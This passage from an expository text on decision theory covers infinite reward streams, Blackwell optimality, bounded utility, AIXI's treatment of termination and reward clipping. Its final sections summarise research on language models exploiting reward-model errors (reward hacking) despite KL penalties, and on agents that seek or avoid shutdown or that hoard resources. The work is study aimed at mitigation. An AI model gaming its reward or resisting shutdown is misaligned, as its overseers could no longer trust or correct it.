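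Either limit can exist without the other. The stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … has an average of 1/2, but at γ = 0.9 its future value alternates forever between 0.526 just before a 1 and 0.474 just before a 0. The stream with doubling runs has no average, but its future value converges to 1/2 with weights of $1/(k \ln^2 k)$, because the agent then looks so far ahead that it averages over more and more runs. With weights of $1/(k(k+1))$, the future value converges exactly when the average exists.

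### Blackwell optimality

A policy is Blackwell-optimal if there is some $\bar\gamma < 1$ such that it maximises discounted value for every discount factor γ between $\bar\gamma$ and 1. The mathematician David Blackwell studied such policies in 1962. In the three-state example, taking 1 first is Blackwell-optimal.

Blackwell proved that every finite decision process has such a policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline a proof using only policies that always take the same action in the same state. There are finitely many of these, and for each γ at least one is best from every state.

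1. A policy's value in each state is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This gives one linear equation per state, and solving the equations makes each value a ratio of two polynomials in γ.
2. The difference between two policies' values in a state is then also a ratio of polynomials. It is either always zero or zero for only finitely many γ.
3. There are finitely many pairs of policies and finitely many states. There is therefore a last point below 1 at which any two values cross.
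4. Beyond that point no ranking changes, so a policy that is best for one γ is best for all higher ones.

*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that this also means the range of discount factors splits into finitely many intervals, with a single policy optimal throughout each.

A Blackwell-optimal policy always has the highest average reward, because the scaled discounted value approaches the average. But a policy with the highest average reward isn't always Blackwell-optimal. For example, a policy that receives 0 and then 1 forever may have the highest average, but it isn't Blackwell-optimal if another policy receives 10 and then 1 forever.

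The average, the bias and Blackwell optimality belong to a single scale. For a policy in a finite process, the discounted value near γ = 1 is

$$V = \frac{g}{1-\gamma} + h + c_1(1-\gamma) + c_2(1-\gamma)^2 + \cdots$$

Policies are compared first by the average $g$, then by the bias $h$, and then by the later terms in order. A Blackwell-optimal policy is better at the first term where it differs from another policy. In the three-state example, the averages and biases are equal, so the comparison depends on $c_1$. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) numbers these terms, starting with −1 for the average and 0 for the bias. It shows that if the process has $n$ states and the rewards are whole numbers no larger than $W$, the number of terms that must be checked grows at most like $\sqrt{n(1+\log W)}$.

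The criteria compare as follows:

| Criterion | 10, 1, 1, 1, … or 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 0, 2, 0, … or 0, 2, 0, 2, … | 1, 0, 0, 0, … or 0, 1, 0, 0, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | tie | tie | tie |
| Average, then bias | first | tie | tie |
| Overtaking | first | no ranking | tie |
| Blackwell | first | first | first |

The last column shows that Blackwell's criterion is slightly impatient. It ranks the earlier reward higher because, for every γ below 1, a reward of 1 now is worth more than a reward of 1 at the next step. This impatience never outweighs a difference in average or bias, but it does break ties. It also explains the result in the middle column, where each stream is ahead by 1 half the time and the first stream is ahead first. Someone who shares Ramsey's objection to discounting could reasonably stop at bias and treat the two streams as equally good.

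### How close to 1 the discount factor must be

The threshold $\bar\gamma$ depends on the process. In the earlier choice between 1 per step now and 2 per step after ten steps, it was about 0.933. It can be much closer to 1 in a process that is only slightly more complicated.

Suppose an agent can receive 1 per step or start flipping a coin. While flipping, it receives nothing, and each tails sends it back to the start. After 20 heads in a row, it receives 2 per step forever. This process has 21 states, and getting 20 heads in a row takes about 2.1 million flips on average. Flipping has the higher average reward, but it has the higher discounted value only if $1 - \gamma$ is below about 1 in 2.1 million. Each extra head required halves this threshold.

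Allamigeon and colleagues cite earlier results showing that $1/(1-\bar\gamma)$ can grow at least in proportion to $2^{n/3}$ for processes with $n$ states. This limits the practical use of Blackwell's theorem, because standard discounted methods take longer to compute as $1/(1-\gamma)$ grows. An agent that sets γ to 0.999 may therefore follow a policy with a poor average reward and have no easy way to tell.

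Blackwell's theorem also depends on having finitely many policies and possible transition probabilities. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) considers an agent that is unsure of the transition probabilities and plans for the worst ones in some set. In one example, two actions have the same average reward, but their discounted values cross infinitely often as γ approaches 1, so no policy is Blackwell-optimal.

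### Learning without discounting

An agent that doesn't know its environment can learn the average and the bias from experience. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) describes the basic method, R-learning. Like Q-learning, the standard discounted method, it estimates how good each action is in each state, but it subtracts the current estimate of the average reward from every reward. Its estimates for each action then measure how much that action gains or loses relative to the average, so they can stay finite without a discount factor.

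Discounted algorithms remain common even when the goal is average reward. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tests several well-known discounted algorithms on tasks that never end but scores them by average reward. It justifies this with Grand-Clément and Petrik's result that every discounted-optimal policy is also average-optimal once γ is close enough to 1. This justification assumes that the algorithm finds an optimal policy.

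*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) objects that large neural networks only approximate the best action in each state. A change that helps from one starting state may then hurt from another, so the policy that discounting favours depends on where the agent starts. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) reports that several earlier average-reward methods outperformed their discounted counterparts in simulated robot control, especially on tasks with long horizons.

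In September 2026, *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* tested an average-reward method on three standard problems: balancing a pole on a cart, crossing a frozen lake and playing blackjack. All three normally end, so the experimenters returned the agent to a starting state after each episode. The distance between the policy's parameters and a reference set, averaged over ten runs, fell steadily. The reference set came from long runs of the same algorithm, so the experiment shows that the method settles down but not that it settles on a good policy.

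*Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) uses the same restarts and changes the transition probabilities so that the agent can get from any state to any other. For example, if an action always leads to the third of five states, the modified action leads there with probability 0.9 and to each of the others with probability 0.025. This guarantees that the average doesn't depend on the starting state, but it also removes irreversible mistakes. Hutter considers such assumptions unrealistic because some events, such as losing an arm, are irreversible.

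Blackwell's tie-breaking rule has found a use in training language models to reason more briefly. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, give a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and multiply it by γ for every token of reasoning. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$, and its successful answers take $L$ steps on average, its value near γ = 1 is approximately

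$$p\,\bigl[1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\bigr].$$

Among finitely many policies, a Blackwell-optimal one therefore has the highest accuracy and, among the most accurate, the shortest successful answers. But γ has to be very close to 1 for discounted value to rank policies this way. Suppose one policy is right 91 percent of the time after 218 tokens and another is right 90 percent of the time after 100 tokens. The first has the higher value only if γ is above about 0.9999.

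The experiment compared training with and without the discount on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. Results are averages over three training runs and ten evaluations of each.

| Model | Problems | Accuracy without and with discount | Tokens without and with discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06%, 91.07% | 218, 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87%, 81.07% | 125, 109 |
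| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80%, 64.55% | 491, 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.48%, 24.75% | 328, 258 |

Answers became 13 to 22 percent shorter with almost no change in accuracy. Ayoub and colleagues chose γ by trial rather than calculating it from the theory. Among the values that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, they kept the one that gave the shortest answers. The similar accuracy is therefore partly a result of this selection, although the evaluations were separate. In further runs with another model, heavier discounting kept shortening the answers but could lower accuracy, as the theory predicts.

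### When waiting is always better

In a process with infinitely many states, there may be no best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent can collect a single reward by acting at any step $t$, and the reward is $1 - 1/t$. The reward is 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.999 at step 1,000. Without discounting, it is always better to act one step later. But an agent that always waits gets nothing, which is no better than the worst it could do by acting.

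The agent with a moving horizon in the previous section also postponed forever, because its preferences kept changing. This agent's preferences never change, but it has no best plan to follow because every plan to act is worse than another plan to act.

Hutter describes the same problem with a finite lifetime. An agent that lives for $m$ steps should act at step $m$. As $m$ increases, the best time to act gets later, and in the limit the agent never acts, which leads Hutter to comment that immortal agents are lazy. The agent's reward under the best plan approaches 1, but its reward under the limiting plan is 0.

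None of the criteria in this section solves the problem:

- Average reward treats every policy as equally good, including never acting, because a single reward doesn't affect the average.
- By the overtaking criterion, acting at any step from the second on is better than acting earlier.
- With a discount factor γ, waiting from step $t$ to step $t+1$ is worthwhile only if γ is above $1 - 1/t^2$. The agent acts at step 4 if γ = 0.9, at step 32 if γ = 0.999 and at step 317 if γ = 0.99999. No policy is best for every γ close to 1, so none is Blackwell-optimal.

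If acting at step $t$ instead gives a reward of $1 - 1/t$ at every later step, policies no longer all have the same average reward, but no policy maximizes it.

Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition excludes the example. Waiting forever is worth 0, but it shares its first million steps with histories worth more than 0.999999. A continuous utility function would have to value waiting forever at 1, which seems wrong for an agent that receives nothing. The agent could instead settle for getting within 0.001 of the upper limit by acting at step 1,000 or later. This avoids the worst result, but the margin is arbitrary.

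### Improvements and reorderings

We might hope for a criterion that responds to every improvement and treats all times alike. Economists who study fairness between generations have formalized both requirements. Under strong Pareto, one stream is better than another if it is at least as good at every step and better at some step. Under the strongest form of impartiality, reordering a stream never changes its value, even if infinitely many rewards move.

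These two principles are incompatible, a result that Ord credits to a 1998 paper by Luc Lauwers. A simple proof uses the streams

$$x = 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, \ldots \qquad y = 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, \ldots$$

The second stream has a 1 instead of a 0 at step 2 and is otherwise the same, so Strong Pareto makes it better. But both streams contain infinitely many 1s and 0s, so we can match the first 1 in $x$ with the first 1 in $y$, the second with the second, and so on, and do the same for the 0s. This matching uses every reward in both streams exactly once, so $y$ is a reordering of $x$, and impartiality makes them equally good. The proof doesn't assume that the ranking is complete or transitive, or that it assigns numbers to streams.

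Average reward satisfies neither principle. It is the same for $x$ and $y$, even though $y$ is an improvement, and some reorderings change it. For example, if we move the 1s in $x$ to steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the 0s to the other steps, the average falls from 1/2 to 0.

Strong Pareto can also imply that merely delaying a stream makes it worse. In Ord's example, delaying the stream 1, 2, 3, … by one step, with 0 in the first position, gives 0, 1, 2, …, which has 1 unit less at every step and is therefore worse under Strong Pareto.

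A weaker principle, Finite Anonymity, requires only that reordering finitely many rewards make no difference. Overtaking satisfies both this principle and Strong Pareto if we count two streams as equal when their running totals are equal from some step on. Blackwell's criterion satisfies Strong Pareto but violates Finite Anonymity, because it ranks 1, 0, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, ….

### What a complete ranking requires

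Overtaking leaves some streams unranked and gives no stream a value. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no assignment of real numbers to streams can satisfy both Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity, even if the streams contain only 0s and 1s.

List all the fractions between 0 and 1 as $q_1, q_2, q_3, \ldots$. For each real number $s$ between 0 and 1, let $x(s)$ be the stream that has 1 at step $n$ if $q_n < s$, and 0 otherwise. Let $y(s)$ be the same stream with its first 0 raised to 1. By Strong Pareto, $y(s)$ has a higher value than $x(s)$, so there is a gap between their values.

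Take a number $u$ larger than $s$. Infinitely many fractions lie between $s$ and $u$, so $x(u)$ pays 1 at infinitely many steps where $x(s)$ pays 0. The stream $y(s)$ has only one 1 that $x(s)$ lacks. If $x(u)$ pays 0 at that step, we can swap that 0 with one of the 1s that $x(u)$ has and $x(s)$ lacks. By Finite Anonymity, the swap doesn't change the stream's value. Either way, we have a stream with the same value as $x(u)$ that pays at least as much as $y(s)$ at every step and more at infinitely many. The value of $x(u)$ is therefore higher than that of $y(s)$, so the gap for $u$ lies entirely above the gap for $s$.

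Every real number between 0 and 1 thus has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap. But each gap contains a fraction, which is a contradiction because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

A rule that assigns real numbers must therefore violate one of the two principles. Discounting violates Finite Anonymity. So does a proposal by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky, which adds a term for the distant future to the discounted value. Under her proposal, an agent could, for instance, give equal weight to the scaled discounted value at γ = 0.9 and to the average reward.

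Under this mixture, waiting longer can always be better, even in a finite process. Suppose the agent receives 1 per step and can at any time switch to ten steps of no reward followed by 2 per step forever. Switching after $k$ steps is worth about $1.5 - 0.15 \times 0.9^k$, so switching later is always better, but never switching is worth only 1.

Complete rankings of streams that satisfy both Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity exist if they don't have to use real numbers. Ord's hyperreal sums provide one for each ultrafilter, but nobody can fully specify an ultrafilter. Ord reports that this limitation is unavoidable, because work by William Zame (2007), Lauwers (2010) and Dubey (2011) shows that any ranking satisfying both principles is either incomplete or depends on the axiom of choice. We can prove that complete rankings exist, but we can't write one down as a rule for an agent to follow.

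Zame also showed that the gaps in such rankings are large. Suppose the rewards in two streams are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Under any ranking that satisfies Finite Anonymity, the pairs in which neither stream is better have outer measure 1, so no set of pairs with probability below 1 contains them all.

Overtaking fails for such pairs because the difference between the running totals is a random walk that is equally likely to move up or down, and with probability 1 it changes sign infinitely often. The expected rewards of a fixed policy in a finite decision process are far more regular, which is why a best policy by Blackwell's criterion always exists there.

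## Bounded utility and how it changes choices

The criteria in the previous section change how an agent adds up rewards. A bounded utility function instead keeps the ordinary sum and limits the size of each term. Savage's axioms already require such a limit. This limit makes every expected utility finite, but it also changes how the agent chooses between ordinary options whose expected utilities were finite without it.

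### Why every expectation becomes finite

Suppose no outcome has a utility above $B$ or below $-B$. Then for any lottery,

$$\sum_n p_n\,|u(x_n)| \;\leq\; B \sum_n p_n = B.$$

The sum converges absolutely, so it has the same finite value in every order.

For example, let $x$ be a gain in units of something valuable, such as happy days, and let its utility be

$$u(x) = 1 - e^{-x/1000}.$$

If a gain of $x$ units has utility $1 - e^{-x/1000}$, gains of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units have utilities of 0.095, 0.632 and 0.99995, and no gain has a utility as high as 1. A St Petersburg game that pays $2^n$ units with probability $2^{-n}$ has an expected utility of about 0.0101, the same as a sure gain of 10.1 units. Menger's construction fails here because it needs a prize with a utility of at least 2.

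The proof requires utility to be bounded both above and below. If we use the same formula for losses, a loss of 10,000 units has a utility of about −22,000, and utility falls without limit as losses grow. If the Pasadena game's payoffs are in these units, its expected utility is then minus infinity, and the agent would accept any sure loss to avoid playing. The function $x/(1000+|x|)$ is bounded on both sides because it always lies between −1 and 1.

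### Repeated Pasadena games

Bounding utility above and below gives the Pasadena game a value, but that value depends on the agent's utility function. An agent with the utility function $x/(1000+|x|)$ finds one play as good as a sure 0.69 units. If we replace the 1,000 with 1, utility levels off at much smaller payoffs, and one play is worth only 0.29 units.

Sprenger and Heesen accept that agents may disagree about what a single play is worth, but prove that they come to agree about the average of many plays. If each agent has a continuous, bounded utility function that always rises with the payoff, the price each puts on the average payoff of $n$ plays approaches the game's weak expectation, $\ln 2$, as $n$ grows.

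The proof splits the possible averages into two groups. Let $A_n$ be the average of $n$ plays, let $\mu$ be the weak expectation, and let $C$ be the largest size that any utility can have. With a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$, the average is so close to $\mu$ that its utility differs from $u(\mu)$ by less than some small $\delta$. Otherwise the average could be anything, but its utility still can't differ from $u(\mu)$ by more than $2C$. Therefore

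$$\bigl|E[u(A_n)] - u(\mu)\bigr| \;\leq\; (1-\varepsilon)\,\delta + 2C\varepsilon.$$

Both terms shrink towards zero as $n$ grows. Without a bound, the second term could be infinite no matter how small $\varepsilon$ was. For an agent with linear utility, the average of a trillion Pasadena games has no expected value, just like a single game.

This gives weak expectation some of the authority that Easwaran claimed for it, but only over long runs and only for the average payoff. The agents may still disagree about the total payoff from $n$ plays, because their utilities aren't proportional to payoffs.

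### Limits on each reward and limits on whole histories

Designers of agents often limit the reward at each step, for instance to between 0 and 1, but this doesn't limit the total over an endless future. A machine that gives a reward of 1 per step and lasts $2^n$ steps with probability $2^{-n}$, for $n = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, has an infinite expected total.

To make every expectation finite, we have to bound the utility of whole histories. Discounting bounded rewards does this. If we want to treat all dates alike, we can instead add up the rewards without discounting and apply a bounded function to the total $T$, such as $1 - e^{-T/1000}$. With this function, the machine is worth as much as 10.1 guaranteed steps of reward.

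This second method doesn't help rank endless streams. The streams 1, 1, 1, … and 2, 2, 2, … both have infinite totals, so each has a utility of 1.

### Sure gains, long shots and losses

With $u(x) = 1 - e^{-x/1000}$, a sure gain of 1,000 has a utility of 0.632. Utility is always below 1, so a 60 percent chance of any gain has an expected utility below 0.6. The agent therefore prefers the sure 1,000 to a 60 percent chance of a trillion. In general, the agent prefers a sure gain to any gamble whose chance of a gain is no higher than the sure gain's utility.

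| Sure gain | Utility | Chance at or below which the agent refuses any larger gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.095 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 0.393 | 39.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.950 | 95.0% |
| 5,000 | 0.993 | 99.3% |

This is the timidity that Beckstead and Thomas describe. A lower limit on utility has the opposite effect on losses. If a loss of $x$ has a utility of $-(1-e^{-x/1000})$, a sure loss of 1,000 has a utility of −0.632, while a 60 percent chance of a loss can't have an expected utility below −0.6. The agent would therefore accept a 60 percent chance of a catastrophe of any size to avoid the sure loss.

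In the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University, the philosopher Petra Kosonen points out that if total well-being has no limit, an agent with bounded utility can't make its utility proportional to that total. Even an agent that is trying to help everyone will then sometimes choose a prospect that is better for nobody and worse for some.

For example, suppose one plan gives two people 1,000 units of well-being each if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. A second plan gives the first person 990 units on heads and the second person 990 on tails. Both people would prefer the first plan, which offers each of them the same chance of a larger benefit. But the first plan has an expected utility of $0.5 \times 0.865 = 0.432$, while the second guarantees a total of 990, with a utility of 0.628. The agent therefore chooses the plan that is worse for both. Someone might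 defend this choice as reasonable because it avoids the outcome in which nobody gets anything. Any agent whose utility grows more slowly as total well-being rises will make some choices of this kind, even if its utility has no limit.

### Value that already exists

Wilkinson argued that an agent's charitable choices shouldn't depend on how much value ancient Egypt contained. We can work out exactly which utility functions meet this requirement when that amount is known.

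Suppose that adding any amount $b$ to every outcome never changes the agent's ranking of gambles. Two utility functions rank all finite gambles alike only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so

$$u(x+b) = \alpha(b)\,u(x) + \beta(b).$$

If $u$ is smooth, comparing the slopes of the two sides gives $u'(x+b) = \alpha(b)\,u'(x)$. Setting $x = 0$ shows that $\alpha(b) = u'(b)/u'(0)$. If we write $g$ for this ratio, then

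$$g(x+b) = g(x)\,g(b),$$

and the only continuous solutions are $g(b) = e^{kb}$ for some constant $k$. There are three possibilities:

- If $k = 0$, the slope is constant and utility is linear, with no limit on either side.
- If $k$ is negative, utility has the form $-e^{-|k|x}$, up to scale, with an upper limit but no lower one.
- If $k$ is positive, utility has the form $e^{kx}$, with a lower limit but no upper one.

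If total value can be arbitrarily high or low, no utility function bounded on both sides ranks gambles independently of existing value. This result doesn't apply to an agent whose total value can't fall below zero. For such an agent, the function $1 - e^{-x/1000}$, where $x$ is total value, stays between 0 and 1 and ranks gambles the same way however much value the agent already has.

With $x/(1000+|x|)$, existing value does matter. Suppose the agent can add 100 units for certain or take a half chance of adding 210.

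| Units that already exist | Utility after adding 100 | Expected utility of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | −0.4737 | −0.4707 | gamble |
| 0 | 0.0909 | 0.0868 | sure gain |
| 10,000 | 0.90991 | 0.90994 | gamble |

An agent that doesn't know how much value exists has to average over the possibilities, and an unlikely possibility can determine its choice. In this example, the sure gain's advantage when nothing exists yet is about 127 times the gamble's advantage when 10,000 units exist. An agent that assigns 99 percent probability to 10,000 units and 1 percent to none therefore still takes the sure gain.

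A participant in the forum discussion *how do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain* replies that unbounded utilities are just as hard to evaluate, and that worrying about ancient Egypt is futile either way. But an agent with linear utility doesn't need to know what happened in Egypt to compare gambles with finite expectations, because it adds the same amount to the expected utility of each gamble.

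### Ord's objection

Ord objects that bounding utility changes our values in finite cases to solve a problem with infinite ones. Someone who adopts a bound can no longer hold that creating an additional happy life is equally good however many others there will be. If $x$ counts lives and utility is $1 - e^{-x/1000}$, one more life after the first 10,000 adds about 1/22,000 as much utility as the first. Ord considers such a change premature, since there are other ways to handle infinite sums.

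Sprenger and Heesen would reply that value does level off. For most people, having $10^{50}$ dollars is practically no different from having $10^{100}$, because either amount buys everything they want. Sprenger and Heesen add that when utility is bounded, more money can still always add some utility, but the addition is negligible for someone who is already extremely rich.

This reply is persuasive for money that people spend on themselves but much less so for lives, because the 10,001st person gains as much from being alive as the first. But how much a bound distorts judgments about finite cases depends on how high it is. If we replace 1,000 with $10^{15}$ in the formula, the millionth life adds only one part in a billion less than the first. A defender of bounded utility can therefore keep nearly all ordinary moral judgments by choosing a very high bound.

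### What a high bound leaves in place

A very high bound also leaves most of the fanatical choices unchanged. Suppose Pascal's utility for $x$ happy days is $1 - e^{-x/10^{20}}$. His wallet is worth one happy day, which has a utility of about $10^{-20}$. The mugger promises $10^{18}$ happy days, which have a utility of about 0.01. If the probability that the mugger delivers is $10^{-16}$, the promise has an expected utility of about $10^{-18}$, roughly a hundred times the utility of the wallet, so Pascal still hands it over.

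*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a blog post defending bounded utility, claims that a bounded agent can't be exploited this way. That is true only if the agent considers the mugger's story unlikely enough. Pascal will turn down any promise that he thinks has less than a $10^{-20}$ chance of being kept, but if the bound on his utility were higher, the probability would have to be lower.

The devil's trades, which each offer ten times as many years at 0.999 times the probability, show the same pattern. An agent with utility $1 - e^{-x/s}$, where $x$ is in years, accepts trades until $x$ is ten times its scale $s$.

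| Scale $s$ in years | Trades accepted | Chance of getting the years |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{9}$ | 10 | 0.990 |
| $10^{693}$ | 694 | 0.50 |
| $10^{6904}$ | 6,905 | 0.001 |
| $10^{50{,}000}$ | 50,001 | less than $10^{-21}$ |

*Tiny probabilities of great value* notes that someone who makes 50,000 trades could have had ten billion years of life with a probability above 0.99. The agent in the first row stops trading at exactly that point. The agent in the last row has bounded utility too, but it almost certainly dies soon.

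An agent close to its utility bound still has reason to protect what it has. Suppose an agent with utility $1 - e^{-x/1000}$ has 10,000 units and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing them all. Further units could add at most 0.00005 to its utility, but removing the risk would add about 0.001. The agent would give up to 3,137 units to remove the risk, while an agent with linear utility would give no more than 10.

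An agent whose utility is 1 if it completes a task and 0 otherwise is an even clearer case. Even when it is 99.9 percent sure it has succeeded, it prefers to use every spare resource to check its work or guard the result, as long as this raises its chance of success at all. To prevent this, a designer would have to make the agent's utility fall as it uses more resources.

### Negative rewards and termination

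AIXI's rewards lie between 0 and 1. Rewards between −1 and 0 would bound utility equally well, but they can reverse the agent's behaviour if the process can end.

Some programs in AIXI's prior stop producing percepts, so the agent's probabilities for its next percept add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They prove that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, dying is equivalent to entering a permanent state where the reward is always 0.

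Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can either continue a process that gives a reward of 0.3 per step or end it. Continuing is worth 3 and ending is worth 0, so the agent continues. If we subtract 1 from every reward, continuing is worth −7 and ending is still worth 0, so the agent ends the process. If every policy ran forever, the subtraction would lower each policy's value by 10 and leave their ranking unchanged. The ranking changes here because ending the process avoids the subtractions.

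Martin and colleagues prove two results about an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to end it immediately, as long as some alternative has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Both results follow from comparing the value of the alternatives with 0, the value of ending.

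AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but surviving leads it to underestimate the danger. Suppose it starts out equally confident in two hypotheses that differ only in its chance of dying at each step, which is 10 percent under one and zero under the other. After it has survived 100 steps, its odds on the dangerous hypothesis are about 1 to 38,000, even if that hypothesis is true. It can never observe its own death, the event that would count against the safe hypothesis. It may still believe that an action it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

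Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would shut itself down once it became capable of doing so. They admit that an agent seeking its own destruction would also be dangerous, and that real agents may behave differently from their uncomputable models. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they find it equally natural to treat it as ignorance about what comes next. A designer can also remove the effect by modelling termination as an explicit state and shifting its reward along with all the others.

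### Clipped rewards in video games

Designers of trained agents also limit rewards, though mainly to keep learning stable. DQN was an early deep-learning agent for Atari video games, and its reward was the increase in the game's score. Scores vary widely between games, so its designers clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the agent then can't tell large rewards from small ones. If it can hit either ten targets worth 10 points each or one target worth 1,000, it prefers the ten. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes clipping as one of several ways designers train an agent on one objective and evaluate it on another.

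*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) tested Pop-Art as an alternative to clipping. Pop-Art rescales the quantities that the network learns to predict but leaves the rewards unchanged. Without clipping, the typical size of the learning updates ranged over more than six orders of magnitude across games. Clipping reduced the range to almost four, and Pop-Art reduced it to less than two. Pop-Art also changed how agents played. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level.

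*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained each agent on all 57 games at once and reported its median score relative to human players. The standard agent scored about 60 percent with clipped rewards and close to 0 without clipping. With Pop-Art, the agent scored 110 percent with clipping and 101 percent without.

Clipping was therefore essential for the standard agent, but rescaling gave most of the same benefit without changing the goal. The strong results with clipping may not carry over to other tasks. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains that many Atari games happen to be designed in a way that suits collecting many rewards regardless of their size.

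### Errors in learned rewards

When developers train a language model with human feedback, the rewards come from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. This reward model makes mistakes, and the language model can score well by exploiting them, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original language model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

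Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that this penalty can fail if very large errors are not rare enough. Suppose the original model's answers get a score above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, and the highest scores are all errors. A policy could raise the chance of a score above a million from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-5}$. Scores above a million average two million, so this adds about 20 to its expected reward, while the divergence is only about 0.00015. Shifting probability to even higher scores could give the same gain with as small a divergence as we like, without improving the answers. If the chance of a score above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, a gain of 20 would require a divergence of at least about 17.

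A limit on each answer's reward prevents this. If scores must lie between 0 and 10, a divergence of 0.00015 can't raise the expected reward by more than about 0.09. Limiting only the expected reward doesn't work, because a policy can raise the average of the unlimited scores to any level with almost no divergence, and so reach the limit without improving its answers.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models and found little sign of the dangerous pattern. They searched for token sequences with very high scores, but a policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1 percent of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in expected reward, with a divergence of about 13. They warned that later reward models might have larger errors.

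More recently, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested bounded rewards directly in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They subtracted the reward model's score for a reference answer from its score for a given answer, then applied the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-x})$ to the difference. An answer that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5. A lead of 2 points gives 0.88 and a lead of 5 gives 0.993. However large the lead, the reward stays below 1. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with several versions of the reward. Another language model then compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model, with a correction for answer length.

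| Reward used in training | Limits | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | none | 0.1% |
| Score in standard deviations from the running mean | none | 0.03% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | move during training | 0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | upper limit only | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 0 and 1 | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 0 and 1 | 70.8% |

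The two rewards bounded above and below did best. But averaging the weights of several reward models, with no bound on the reward, also reached 60.7 percent, so a bound isn't the only remedy. The table compares the models after one full pass through the training data. The model trained on raw scores got worse as training continued, so stopping earlier would have made it look better.

The sigmoid reduces what the policy gains from extreme scores, but it never changes which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher, so it can't correct a reward model that prefers the wrong answer. It also makes learning more stable. The training algorithm in this experiment relies on a critic, a network that predicts future reward, and very large rewards make its predictions unreliable. Fu and colleagues found a smaller benefit with GRPO, an algorithm without a critic, which suggests that much of the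 improvement comes from easier learning rather than a better objective.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, trained a model on the sum of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score. They replaced each positive harmlessness score $r$ with $\ln(1+r)$, which grows more and more slowly but has no upper bound, and doubled each negative one. An answer with scores of 4 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness then gets −2, while one with scores of 1 and 0 still gets 1. Without the change, both would get 1.

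Another language model compared the new model's answers with the ordinary model's. Excluding ties, it judged the new model's answers less harmful in 75 percent of comparisons and more helpful in 52 percent. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed the logarithm, the results hardly changed. When they removed the doubled penalty instead, helpfulness fell sharply because the model often avoided answering. The improvement therefore came mostly from the treatment of bad answers, and the experiment gives little support for levelling off the reward for good ones.
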